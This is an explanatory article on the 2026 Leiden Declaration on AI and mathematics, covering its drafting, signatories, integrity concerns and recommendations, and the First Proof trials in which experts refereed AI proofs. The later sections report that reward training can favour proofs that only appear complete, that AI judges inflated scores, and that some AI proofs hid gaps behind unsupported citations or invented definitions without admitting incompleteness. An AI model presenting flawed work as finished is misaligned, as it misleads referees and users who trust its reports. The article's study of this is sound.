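# The Leiden Declaration's research-integrity concerns about AI-generated mathematical proofs

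## How the Leiden Declaration came about

The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics is a public statement about the use of AI in mathematical research. Sixteen researchers published it on 2 June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union (IMU), the world body of national mathematical organisations, endorsed it the same day. The declaration describes what its signatories value in mathematical research, argues that AI puts those values at risk, and recommends practices to mathematicians, learned societies, funders, governments and companies. It is named after the Dutch city where about 60 people met in September 2025 to discuss the automation of mathematics.

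### Proof, publication and credit

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from accepted assumptions and reaches its conclusion through steps that each follow from what came before. Euclid, for example, proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one. The result's prime factors are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list of primes is complete. A computer could not establish this by listing primes, however long it ran, and the proof also lets a reader see why it is true. The Declaration's sixteen authors, who call themselves the working group, put these two functions first among the values they wanted to preserve, writing that proofs confer "the highest degree of certainty" and impart understanding of why their conclusions are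 true.

Research proofs are much longer than Euclid's, and sometimes only a handful of specialists can follow one. Mathematicians usually post a finished proof on the free online archive arXiv as a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. They then submit it to a journal, whose editor asks one or more specialists to referee it. The referees judge whether the argument is correct, new and important enough for that journal, and they may ask for repairs before the editor accepts it. This can take a year or more for a long paper. Other mathematicians then cite the theorem and build on it, often without rechecking the proof.

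How much journal publication still adds is a matter of opinion. Gowers, a Fields medallist who attended the Leiden meeting, argues in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (2026) that almost all mathematics now spreads through arXiv and that journals provide only "a little extra mark of prestige". But readers can't tell from a preprint whether anyone else has checked the argument, and few people are able to check it.

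A paper also brings its author credit. Gowers notes that judgments of mathematical work affect hiring, promotion and prizes as well as journal acceptance, in a system that rewards a few people generously and does less for many whose work is less visible. A contributor to the International Mathematical Union's newsletter reported that research assessment relies heavily on bibliometrics, meaning counts of papers and citations, and that a growing number of researchers use fraud to improve their figures. Attribution, the naming of the people and works on which a result depends, therefore affects careers. If a later author doesn't credit a young mathematician's lemma, a hiring committee may never hear of it. The people who take credit for a paper by signing it are also responsible for its mistakes.

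### Language models and proof assistants

A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, including mathematical arguments. By default, it writes informal proofs, which are in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. Fluent prose is poor evidence that a proof is correct, so somebody still has to check it line by line.

A proof assistant is a program that does such checking itself if the proof is formal, meaning that it is written in a computer language that makes every step explicit. Breman (2025), in *Workshop "Mechanization and mathematical research"*, a report on the Leiden meeting for a Dutch mathematics magazine, summarises the mathematician Emily Riehl's explanation of these systems there. The assistant contains the rules of a logical system, and a trusted core program, the kernel, applies them to the proof. Lean is the best-known assistant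 in current AI work. The International Congress on Mathematical Software's *Mathematics in Lean* (2026), a session announcement, describes mathematicians using it to formalize new research and developers using it extensively to verify AI output.

Formalization is the translation of a statement or proof from human mathematics into the proof assistant's language. Euclid's theorem, for instance, might become "for every natural number n there is a prime number p at least as large as n". The kernel can certify that a proof establishes exactly this sentence. A human reader still has to judge whether the sentence means that there are infinitely many primes. It does, and this is easy to see, but the judgment gets hard when a statement depends on pages of specialised definitions. A formal statement whose meaning differs from what its readers think it means is a misformalization.

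Until recently, formalization was slow and required special training. By July 2026, Gowers had used an AI system called Aristotle to formalize a complicated paper in Lean without knowing any Lean. Automatic checking also explains much of the commercial interest in the subject. According to the Declaration, a developer can have a model attempt vast numbers of problems, check the answers with a proof assistant, and use the results to train the model, all without human involvement. Developers also hope that skill at proving theorems will carry over to reasoning in general.

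### From a Cambridge pub to a drafting committee

Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist and historian of science at Leiden University, came to the subject in 2022, when the organisers of a symposium in Toronto asked for a response to an essay by the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh on the automation of mathematical research. In the Lorentz Center's *Interview with Rodrigo Ochigame*, Ochigame recalls that people there who had spent their whole careers in mathematics sat around the coffee table asking what it was they did. Ochigame, Venkatesh, Johan Commelin, Mateja Jamnik and Lenny Taelman later organised a week-long workshop called "Mechanization and Mathematical Research" at the Lorentz Center, a venue for scientific meetings in Leiden.

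In May 2025, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2025) circulated a call for participants titled *Workshop: Mechanisation and Mathematical Research*. It already listed historians, philosophers and computer scientists alongside the mathematicians, as well as Thomas Hubert of Google DeepMind and Albert Jiang of the French AI company Mistral.

The plan for a declaration is older than the workshop. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told the university's news site that the idea arose "in a pub, during a conference in Cambridge". According to Cursor's *Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*, Ursula Martin of Oxford, Michael Harris of Columbia and Ochigame made the plan there. They agreed to start drafting a document with a wider group at the next conference all three would attend, which was the one in Leiden. Leiden University's press release,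 *Leiden Declaration* (2026), instead says that the idea emerged at the workshop. The two versions are easy to reconcile, since the other authors joined at the workshop.

The workshop ran from 15 to 19 September 2025 and had around 60 participants from ten countries. Breman describes them as ranging "from luddite to hardcore formalizer". Some of the concerns that later appeared in the Declaration came up there. When Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalization, described a future in which machines prove the Riemann hypothesis unaided, journal editors in the audience replied that they were already flooded with papers claiming to prove it with the help of language models. A panel disagreed about whether errors that spread through journals do harm or can be fruitful. The last breakout session produced recommendations, including one to separate the interests of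 mathematicians from those of corporations. The participants formed a committee, coordinated by Portegies, Ochigame and Harris, to write a Leiden declaration.

Drafting began at the end of that week, according to Harris's *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). Harris announced the project on 28 October 2025, and writes in an introduction to the press release, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* (2026), that it took longer than expected because the group considered several options for the scope of the text. Portegies ran the process and looked for common ground among the members. The group also sent an early draft to other mathematicians for comment. Ochigame told Leila Sloman, for Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that writing the declaration, which is eleven pages long, was "a long, arduous process" with more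 debate than Ochigame had ever had over a text of that length.

The working group says the drafting took eight months. Sorger (2026), the IMU's secretary general, says six in the editorial *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. Eight months fits the dates better, since the workshop ended on 19 September and the text came out on 2 June.

### The sixteen authors

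Ten of the sixteen authors work mainly in mathematics: Jarod Alper (University of Washington), Alain Chavarri Villarello and Sander Dahmen (Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam), Karthik Ganapathy (University of California, San Diego), Harris, David Holmes (Leiden), Bryna Kra (Northwestern), Bartosz Naskręcki (Adam Mickiewicz University and Warsaw University of Technology), Portegies, and Johannes Schmitt (ETH Zurich). Jamnik (Cambridge), Steven Kelk (Maastricht) and Martin are computer scientists. The other three study mathematics and science from outside: Ochigame, Walter Dean (Warwick), who is a philosopher, and Michael Barany, whom the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* identifies as a historian of science. Some news reports described all sixteen as mathematicians, which is not quite right.

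All sixteen authors list affiliations with universities in the Netherlands, Britain, the United States, Poland and Switzerland. Researchers from companies took part in the workshop, but none is an author.

Harris calls the authors' relations to AI "extremely varied". Harris is near one end of that range, and in a later post, *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* (2026), agrees with every part of a sentence by the writer Ted Chiang that calls language models a fundamentally unethical technology. Harris guesses that most of the other authors would agree too. Portegies told Cursor that it is "incredibly interesting" scientifically that AI can solve more and more problems, but doubted that this shows much about its abilities elsewhere. The workshop's participants were similarly split. Ochigame told the Lorentz Center that some were eager to hand the tedious parts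 of proof writing to computers, while others saw those same parts as a vital and creative side of the craft. The resulting declaration asks for rules on the use of AI rather than a ban.

### The unit-distance announcement

About two weeks before the Declaration was published, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a famous claim by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Many news reports then presented the Declaration as the mathematicians' reply. Sloman's article in Scientific American opens with the shock of that announcement and introduces the guidelines as a way "to address those fears", although it later says that work on the document had begun the previous autumn.

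Harris rejects the story, saying that the authors had discussed the release date for more than a month before settling on 2 June, and that none of them knew OpenAI's announcement was coming. Harris has a stake in this, because the story makes the text look like a frightened reaction to a defeat. But there is evidence from before the announcement that the declaration was already being planned. Breman reported the drafting committee and the planned title in December 2025, and Ochigame mentioned the declaration in the February 2026 interview with the Lorentz Center.

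The mistake is understandable, because the 2 June press release included a statement from Ochigame, reproduced by Harris, that used the unit-distance result to illustrate concerns about closed access and inadequate attribution. The result may also have influenced late changes of wording, but the finished text does not mention it, and it cannot have prompted a project that was already eight months old.

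### The signatures

The IMU announced its endorsement on the day of publication, and Sorger added that not every colleague would agree with every sentence. Individuals could sign on the Declaration's website. Published totals range from 130 to more than 4,400 because they date from different times. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* gave the figure at launch. The exact numbers come from dated copies of the website, the later ones from the Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page.

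| Date in 2026 | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | over 130 | Gizmodo |
| 11 June | over 2,100 | Harris |
| 19 June | 2,616 | Leiden Declaration |
| 26 July | over 3,000 | Gowers |
| 23 September | 4,176 | Leiden Declaration |
| 12 November | 4,440 | Leiden Declaration |
| 13 November | 4,443 | Leiden Declaration |

More than half of the signatures arrived within seventeen days. The list grew by about sixteen names a day between 19 June and 23 September, and by about five a day from then to 12 November.

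Signing the Declaration did not always mean agreeing with all of it. Harris wrote in June that 2,100 mathematicians had signed, but the list also includes engineers, economists, schoolteachers and students. Some people signed with reservations. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, left a comment on the list calling the text important and timely, but its insistence on purely human authorship already unrealistic. Gowers, who was at the workshop, is "very glad" that the Declaration exists and agrees with most of its recommendations to individuals, but did not sign because its wording is in several places more confident than Gowers feels.

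The working group states that the Declaration reflects AI technology and mathematical practice "as of May 2026". By 26 July, Gowers thought that unreliable AI proofs were less of a problem than they had been at the time of the workshop, because the best models invented fewer false claims and automatic formalization had improved. The Leiden Declaration's *News* (2026) page reports that OpenAI announced ten further advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August.

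## What the Declaration warns of and what it asks for

The Leiden Declaration lists five things that mathematicians value in research and five ways AI endangers them. It then makes 23 recommendations: eleven to individual mathematicians, eight to mathematical organisations and not-for-profit funders, and four to policymakers. A separate, unnumbered appeal deals with commercial AI.

### Five values and five threats

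The Leiden Declaration warns that AI threatens every value it lists, and that this often particularly harms students and early-career mathematicians.

| | What mathematicians value | How AI threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proofs that give certainty and explain why a result is true | Convincing but unreliable arguments, which strain the review system |
| 2 | Results with specific authors, who take the credit and answer for errors | Outputs that omit the human work behind them; training on data without permission |
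| 3 | Arguments that people can check without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Rewards for using AI for its own sake, to the disadvantage of people who lack access to it or object to the companies behind it |
| 4 | Evaluation by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Announcements by press release or blog post, without the information that evaluation requires |
| 5 | Expert understanding, and the freedom to choose questions and methods | Priority for questions that suit AI; permanent loss of understanding |

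The third pair fits together awkwardly because the value is openness and the threat is mostly about careers. A proof that depends on a company's closed model would be the obvious danger to openness, but the group puts its complaint about missing information under the fourth threat. Later summaries also differ in how they present the threats. The press release, *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, titles the third threat "Dependence on AI for results to be considered significant". Cursor's article on Portegies includes a lack of transparency about methods among the five concerns and omits exaggerated publicity.

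### What the integrity concerns claim

The first threat the working group describes is that current automated techniques "can produce plausible but unreliable (or even incorrect) arguments", which readers find hard to tell from correct proofs. The style of AI writing may add to the difficulty. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) writes that an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma in a human proof shows readers where the author struggled and where they should slow down. A polished AI text, by his account, can present routine and difficult steps as equally easy. A referee then gets less help in deciding where to look.

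The Declaration extends this warning to formal proofs, where it says the difficulty lies in translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. It does not claim that proof assistants accept faulty steps. The concern is misformalization. For example, if someone formalizes Euclid's theorem but leaves out the condition that the prime must be at least as large as n, the statement becomes "for every natural number n there is a prime number p", which is true as long as a single prime exists. A proof assistant would rightly accept a proof of this statement, and a careless reader might think that the program had confirmed Euclid's theorem.

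Third, the Declaration warns that all this puts increasing pressure on the review system. Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, adds in the press release that inaccurate drafts are easy to produce and that other people will build on them once they enter the literature. Her point isn't in the Declaration, but it explains why false proofs would matter to mathematicians who never use AI.

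The Declaration makes two complaints under the second threat. One is that models trained on published mathematics frequently fail to cite the human work they draw on. The other is that developers obtained training data by systematically exploiting licences and access arrangements that nobody made with AI in mind, or by violating copyright. These complaints need different remedies. An author can search for missing sources before publishing but can't change what went into the model, and a company could pay for every paper in its training data and still sell a model that cites badly.

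Under the fourth threat, the group objects to announcing results through press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper or the other information scientists need to evaluate them. It says such announcements are made for publicity "on market timelines", before other mathematicians can assess the work. Reports tend to exaggerate the importance of the tools, undervalue earlier human contributions, and treat success on specific mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Portegies gave Scientific American the example of AlphaProof. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that this system had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a peer-reviewed journal published the methods.

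The group does not say what information an announcement should contain, which depends on what the company is claiming. Experts can check a theorem if they have the proof. To judge what the theorem shows about the model, they would also need to know how many attempts the system made, how much human help and computing it used, and how close the existing literature had already come to the answer. According to Tao, companies and others frequently leave these details out.

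Concern about the choice of research questions appears in both the third and fifth threats. Rewards for using AI may favour the kinds of problems that AI can address, and the involvement of technology companies may give such problems priority over those that experts consider deeper. The result would be problem-selection bias, a tilt in research towards questions that AI can handle or that make good publicity for it. Unlike statistical bias, which is a systematic error in a measurement or estimate, this bias would not make a theorem any less true. But other questions would receive less attention, and the people who work on them would find it harder to get jobs and grants. The group also fears that pressure on university budgets will push researchers into collaborating with companies on unequal terms.

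The Leiden Declaration addresses hidden AI use only in its recommendations, which ask authors and reviewers to disclose their tools. None of its five threats is about mathematicians who conceal their use of AI, and its complaint about missing information concerns public announcements. Tao is more direct, writing that the scenario to avoid "at all costs" is one in which authors use AI covertly because they fear criticism from their peers. This fear and the incentives the Declaration warns about could affect different people, since authors who expect a reward for using AI have no reason to hide it. For example, a doctoral student with a disapproving supervisor might hide the same tool that a researcher with an industrial partner advertises.

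These claims also vary in how strongly they are worded, which affects how they could be tested. The Declaration says that AI "can" produce convincing false proofs, which one example would establish, but it doesn't say how often this happens. It uses "frequently" and "often" in its complaints about citation and announcements, so counts of present practice could support or undermine them. On problem choice, it describes a "risk" and what "may" happen. These claims are mostly forecasts, and evidence from 2026 can show at most an early trend.

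### The recommendations

The Leiden Declaration asks individual mathematicians to disclose their tools, help reviewers, practise open science, remain responsible for correctness, affirm human authorship and credit their sources. It also asks them to take part in public debate, stay informed about the technology, welcome newcomers from other disciplines, choose tools carefully and consider the ethical consequences of their work.

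The Leiden Declaration asks organisations and funders to build expertise, lead on publishing and reviewing policies, maintain rigour, protect authors' rights and insist on appropriate publication outlets. It also asks them to support public research laboratories, align funding with the Declaration's values and help mathematicians who collaborate with industry. Its four recommendations to policymakers are to strengthen authors' legal protections, distrust hype, regulate the AI industry and invest in public computing.

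The Declaration also raises concerns well beyond research integrity, about warfare, mass surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage, and asks mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work if necessary. It does not say which recommendation addresses which threat, but the recommendations can be roughly matched to the integrity concerns by their content.

| Concern | Practices for individuals | Practices for organisations, funders and governments |
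|---|---|---|
| Plausible but wrong proofs, including misformalized ones (threat 1) | Take sole responsibility for correctness; supply formal proofs where feasible and appropriate | Set standards of rigour, which might include human descriptions of central arguments, formal verification, cross-checks and review before submission |
| Outputs that do not cite their sources (threat 2) | Search for sources and credit them; state where satisfactory attribution is impossible | Develop guidelines on attribution |
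| Training on mathematicians' work without permission (threat 2) | Consider whether a tool's developer respects the Declaration's values | Require consent; let authors opt out in publishing agreements; strengthen legal protections |
| Results announced without the information needed to judge them (threat 4) | Follow open-science principles; explain AI results to the public | Insist on peer-reviewed publication; consult experts instead of relying on press releases |
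| Concealed use of AI (no numbered threat) | Include a disclosure section in papers; be open about AI use in reviewing | Develop guidelines on disclosure |
| Problem-selection bias (threats 3 and 5) | Consider less resource-intensive or non-proprietary tools, and accept delay if necessary | Support independent laboratories and public computing; align funding with mathematical values |

### What authors should do

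The Declaration's main recommendation for openness is a section in each paper titled "Tool and computational resource disclosure". It should cover large language models, machine learning systems, proof assistants and other mathematical software. A mathematician who used only an ordinary algebra program would write one too, so including the section would not by itself mark a paper as AI-assisted. Reviewers should follow the publisher's rules on AI and, where these allow it, explain how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation they make.

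To make reviewing easier, the Declaration also asks authors to provide precise and complete references and, "where feasible and appropriate", formal proofs. A referee who has a formal proof can spend less time checking individual steps and more time checking whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper. The referee still has to decide whether the theorem is new and important.

When mathematicians publish work that used automated techniques, the Declaration places responsibility for the arguments, the results and the citations "exclusively with the human authors". They are therefore responsible for any reference a model invented. But the Declaration doesn't say that authors must understand a proof before they take responsibility for it.

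Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that full responsibility requires a complete understanding of every argument. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) to discuss research practice. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), authors who do not clearly divide their roles should collectively understand the paper in detail, and neither formal nor AI-based checking can replace their responsibility for it. Tao proposes a practical test: nobody should publish a result unless the authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Someone who prompts a model for a proof in an unfamiliar field and submits the formally checked result can satisfy the Declaration's wording simply by accepting responsibility, but would fail Tao's test.

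The Declaration's recommendation on authorship says that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. This rules out listing a model as an author, but it doesn't settle which humans qualify. In a sympathetic blog post titled *The Leiden Declaration*, Dahlgren raises the case of an Erdős problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved after Liam Price prompted it. Experts then verified the solution. Dahlgren thinks naming only those experts as authors would be misleading. Some mathematicians also object to the principle of purely human authorship.

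The Declaration acknowledges that automated tools are bad at crediting ideas, so their users must make a "proactive effort" to find the sources that made a result possible. It asks authors to say so in the publication when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily. Such a statement warns readers that someone unnamed may deserve credit, but authors can include it only if they suspect that a source is missing, which is hardest for someone new to the field.

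In *The Leiden Declaration*, a critical essay, the mathematician Bachman describes a loss of credit that even perfect citation would not prevent. Mathematicians normally cite the results they use directly and leave out the earlier results those depend on. If AI produces a growing share of the intermediate results, later papers will be further removed from human work and will cite it less. Bachman finds nothing in the Declaration's recommendations that addresses this. Human work lost credit this way before AI, as old theorems became common knowledge, but a much larger number of AI proofs could speed up the loss.

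### What institutions and companies should do

In its recommendation on rigour, the Declaration asks organisations to require that AI-assisted results meet standards suited to the risks of the techniques involved. These standards "might include" human descriptions of the central arguments, formal verification "when appropriate", cross-checks between theoretical and computational results, and external review before submission. Because these are only possibilities, an organisation could endorse the Declaration without requiring any of them.

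Formal verification can't replace human descriptions of proofs, because a program can confirm a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Bachman asks what mathematicians should do with a verified proof ten billion lines long, which nobody could read in a lifetime. The Declaration doesn't address this question. Tao would regard even a formally verified proof as incomplete if no human can properly explain it.

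The group also wants organisations to demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. Press releases and blog posts can support publication, but they cannot replace "peer-review or community scrutiny". This recommendation would send more AI-assisted work through a review system that the group says AI is already straining. Formal proofs and review before submission might save referees some time, though review before submission only moves the work to other experts. The Harvard CMSA summit favoured a wider range of outlets, including repositories for AI-generated results and venues for high-quality exposition.

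The recommendation on authors' rights says that developers should not use material for training without consent, but also that publishing agreements should allow authors to opt out. The second rule puts the burden on authors to refuse, so a mathematician who never reads the contract would be protected only under the first. The Declaration doesn't explain how the two rules fit together, and its recommendation to policymakers on the subject is a single sentence about strengthening legal protections.

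The Declaration relies mainly on funding and equipment to counter problem-selection bias. It supports laboratories that study automated mathematics independently of industry, publicly funded computing, and technologies that individual researchers can afford. It asks funders to consider its values when they assess projects with industrial partners, and suggests to individuals that preserving those values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". It does not set out how to decide which problems are important, and leaves that judgment to experts.

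The Declaration makes no numbered recommendations to companies because, the group explains, mathematicians have a recognised role in academic and public policymaking but no comparable role in corporate decisions. It instead calls on "collaborations between mathematicians and industry" to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and to respect employees' and contributors' freedom to speak openly about corporate policies. Ochigame told Scientific American that the call for companies to follow the Declaration's principles was the document's most crucial part. But the wording leaves it unclear whether the call covers results that a company obtains without outside mathematicians.

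### What the text leaves out

The Declaration has no reference list. It names earlier codes, such as the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, and mentions related material from the IMU's publishing committee and two American societies, but it cites no study, case or count for its claims about unreliable proofs, missing citations and copyright violations. The accusation that developers have broken copyright law is a factual claim, and readers can't assess it from the text, even if a statement of principles doesn't need the evidence of a research paper and many mathematicians could supply their own examples. Ochigame told Gizmodo that the group published only once it had reached full consensus, which may partly explain the general wording.

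The Declaration also does not define adequate disclosure. It says the form of the disclosure section "will necessarily evolve", and refers authors to the spirit of UNESCO's recommendation on open science and the FAIR principles, which call for data that other people can find, access, combine and reuse. It does not specify whether authors should disclose the model version, prompts, failed attempts or computing time, even though the section's title mentions computational resources. Leiden University's summary says researchers should disclose prompts, but that word does not appear in the Declaration.

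This leaves room for very different disclosures, as recent papers show. Tao discloses AI assistance in one sentence, which lists literature search, diagrams, text completion and converting slides into a paper, but doesn't name any system. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) has a section with almost the same title as the one the Declaration proposes. In it, the author reports using generative AI for tasks that include sorting literature and writing code, and accepts responsibility for the final text. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) credits Anthropic's Claude with the mathematical ideas, the proofs and the verification code. The author chose the problems, ran the computations and found a substantial number of errors in the model's output. This last account makes clear who did what, which matters more when a model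 supplies the proofs than when it draws the diagrams.

More exact standards exist. Ntampaka et al. (2026), in *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group*, suggest that a useful statement might give the tool and its version, its purpose, the outputs that the authors accepted or rejected, their changes, and the checks they made. Boldt would require the prompts and the precise software setup, as well as a formal proof. Boldt accepts that a model may give a different answer each time, but compares the case to chemistry, where researchers describe an experiment as fully as they can even though chance affects the outcome. Such detail would help other mathematicians learn the method, but some authors could not provide it, since a person using a commercial service may not know exactly which software ran.

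Authors who are asked to disclose their use of AI may not disclose what readers want to know. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined two computer science conferences with disclosure policies and found that 98% of the AI disclosure statements at one and 77% at the other contained no declaration of responsibility, although people consistently expected one. Mathematicians may behave differently, but the finding suggests that if the contents of a disclosure section aren't specified, authors could easily leave out a declaration of responsibility, the commitment that the Leiden Declaration states most firmly.

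The Declaration also has no means of enforcement. Its *About this website* covers signatures and endorsements, but describes no way to check whether signatories follow the recommendations or to complain about those who don't. Journals, employers and funders do have power over mathematicians, and the recommendation to consider the Declaration's values in funding decisions comes closest to a sanction. Some journals have adopted their own rules.

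Supporters of the Declaration generally treat it as a beginning. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University endorsed it in July, in a statement on the Declaration's website that calls the recommendations "intentionally modest". Harris wrote in June that the work of ensuring respect for the principles was only starting. The Fields Institute for Research in Mathematical Sciences in Toronto scheduled a series of panels from September to November 2026 to discuss the recommendations as open problems in practice. The series announcement, *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration*, describes the recommendations as "written at the level of principle" and notes that mathematicians have yet to work out what they mean for referee reports, co-authored papers and classrooms.

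## Trials in which experts referee AI proofs

The best evidence on how often AI proofs are wrong comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems with no published solutions. In its two most recent rounds, specialists refereed the answers much as they would referee journal papers.

### Why a fluent proof may have gaps

Developers train models on mathematics partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring attempts. The simplest checker compares the final answer with a known one. Suppose the problem is to find the sum of the first hundred odd numbers. In one attempt, the model proves that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². In another, it calculates the first few sums, 1, 4 and 9, and assumes that the pattern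 continues. Both attempts arrive at 10,000 and receive the same reward, although only the first contains a proof.

When the task is to prove a given statement, there is no final answer to compare, so a proof assistant or a reader (a person or another model) must score the attempt. Readers can penalise only the gaps they notice, and an attempt that covers a missing step with a confident phrase may score better than one that admits the gap. Tao writes that generative AI "optimizes for the appearance of a satisfactory output" instead of the property that the output should indicate.

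*QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with expert human graders on university-level proofs and found that four of the judges gave significantly higher scores. The average inflation reached 0.36 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on a scale where the human graders gave the best model's proofs 0.91. These models are now old, but a developer who trained a system against such a judge would be rewarding some flawed proofs. This could plausibly explain the errors that referees find, but the trials do not test it directly, and companies publish little about how they train their leading models.

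### The first batch, February 2026

Eleven mathematicians released the first ten First Proof problems in February 2026. Each was a statement from their own research with a proof of at most five pages. They encrypted the proofs and posted them online. *First Proof* (2026) explains that the experiment covered only the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has found the right question and the framework for answering it.

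Anyone could attempt the problems for a week, and the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the answers. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people selected the best of a few attempts. Scientific American reported that several outside submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five of OpenAI's ten answers correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six from Google DeepMind's Aletheia. These totals can't show how often a single attempt without human help is correct, because nobody outside the companies saw the discarded attempts.

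### The second batch, June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, which the organisers ran themselves. They collected ten unpublished problems in fields from computability theory to metric geometry, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the ten, so the test was probably harder than a random sample of lemmas from research papers.

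Four systems took part, all using models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model repeatedly to draft, criticise and revise an answer. ProofCouncil came from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and its developers include Johannes Schmitt, one of the Declaration's authors. The second harness came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with Tao as a principal investigator. These two harnesses relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The third, Princeton's Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and technical faults corrupted its run. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

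Thirty specialists met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the answers, with two or three assigned to each answer. They did not know which system had written which answer. They could call an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to make them without further review. The organisers treated the top two grades as passes. A correct, comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

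| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |
| All four | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 | $9,116 |

ProofCouncil has only nine answers because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering Problem 6. The organisers thought it might well have earned a flawless grade on that problem. This explains why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems.

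### Seven problems in ten, or 44% of answers

At least one of the four systems gave a passing answer on seven of the ten problems, but a referee normally receives one proof, not the best of four. Of the 39 individual answers, 17 (44%) passed. Excluding Momus, 16 of 29 (55%) passed.

The difference is clearest in Problems 3 and 5. Both count among the seven successes, but each received one passing answer and three that the editors rejected. A referee given one of the four at random would have had a 75% chance of getting a rejected proof.

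Taking the best of several attempts can make even a weak system look strong. If each answer independently has a probability p of passing, the probability that at least one of four passes is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, or about 90% when p = 0.44. The actual figure was only 70% because the systems tended to fail on the same problems, as might be expected when three of them shared a base model. A user with four answers would also still have to work out which one is correct.

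The costs ranged from $8 to $951 per problem. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper by that system's developers, reports an average of about $350 for ProofCouncil and $12 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone. On the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil had six passes and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had four. Dividing each system's total cost by its passes gives about $23 per accepted proof for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, $531 for ProofCouncil and $960 for UCLA, excluding any pay for referees.

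An answer could pass even if a journal would probably have rejected it. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 adapted parts of a published paper by Richard Schwartz almost line by line, including the labels, without citing it. Referees said a similar human submission would probably be rejected immediately, but the answer passed with minor revisions because its mathematics was correct.

### What the referees found

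The referees repeatedly complained that the answers explained routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. Sometimes the answers justified the crucial claim by appealing to "standard arguments", and sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain it. In at least seven of the 22 failing answers, a decisive step relied on a citation that did not support the claim.

ChatGPT's proof for Problem 5 was convincing but flawed. The problem is to determine whether a system described by an equation for a quantity that changes under random noise can have more than one invariant measure, roughly a long-run statistical equilibrium. It cannot, and ChatGPT reached this conclusion with what it presented as a complete proof. At the key point, however, it treated a result that holds for almost every starting state as if it held for every one. The exceptions may have probability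 zero, but the argument for uniqueness had to cover them. Abouzaid and colleagues judged that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a flawless proof, using an approach that the human authors had not taken.

Other errors were easier for a specialist to recognise. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 cited an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, for a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. For Problem 3, the referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma that UCLA's answer depended on. A slightly weakened version of a similar lemma in ChatGPT's answer would have implied a conjecture that is still open. Momus's answer to Problem 10 relied on an invented definition.

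Not every failing proof was deceptive, since at least five of the 22 included a statement that they were incomplete. One of these was a ProofCouncil answer to Problem 4 that made some real progress. No such statement is mentioned in the summaries of ChatGPT's five failures. The prompt may be partly responsible, since OpenAI told the model not to return "until a complete proof is achieved".

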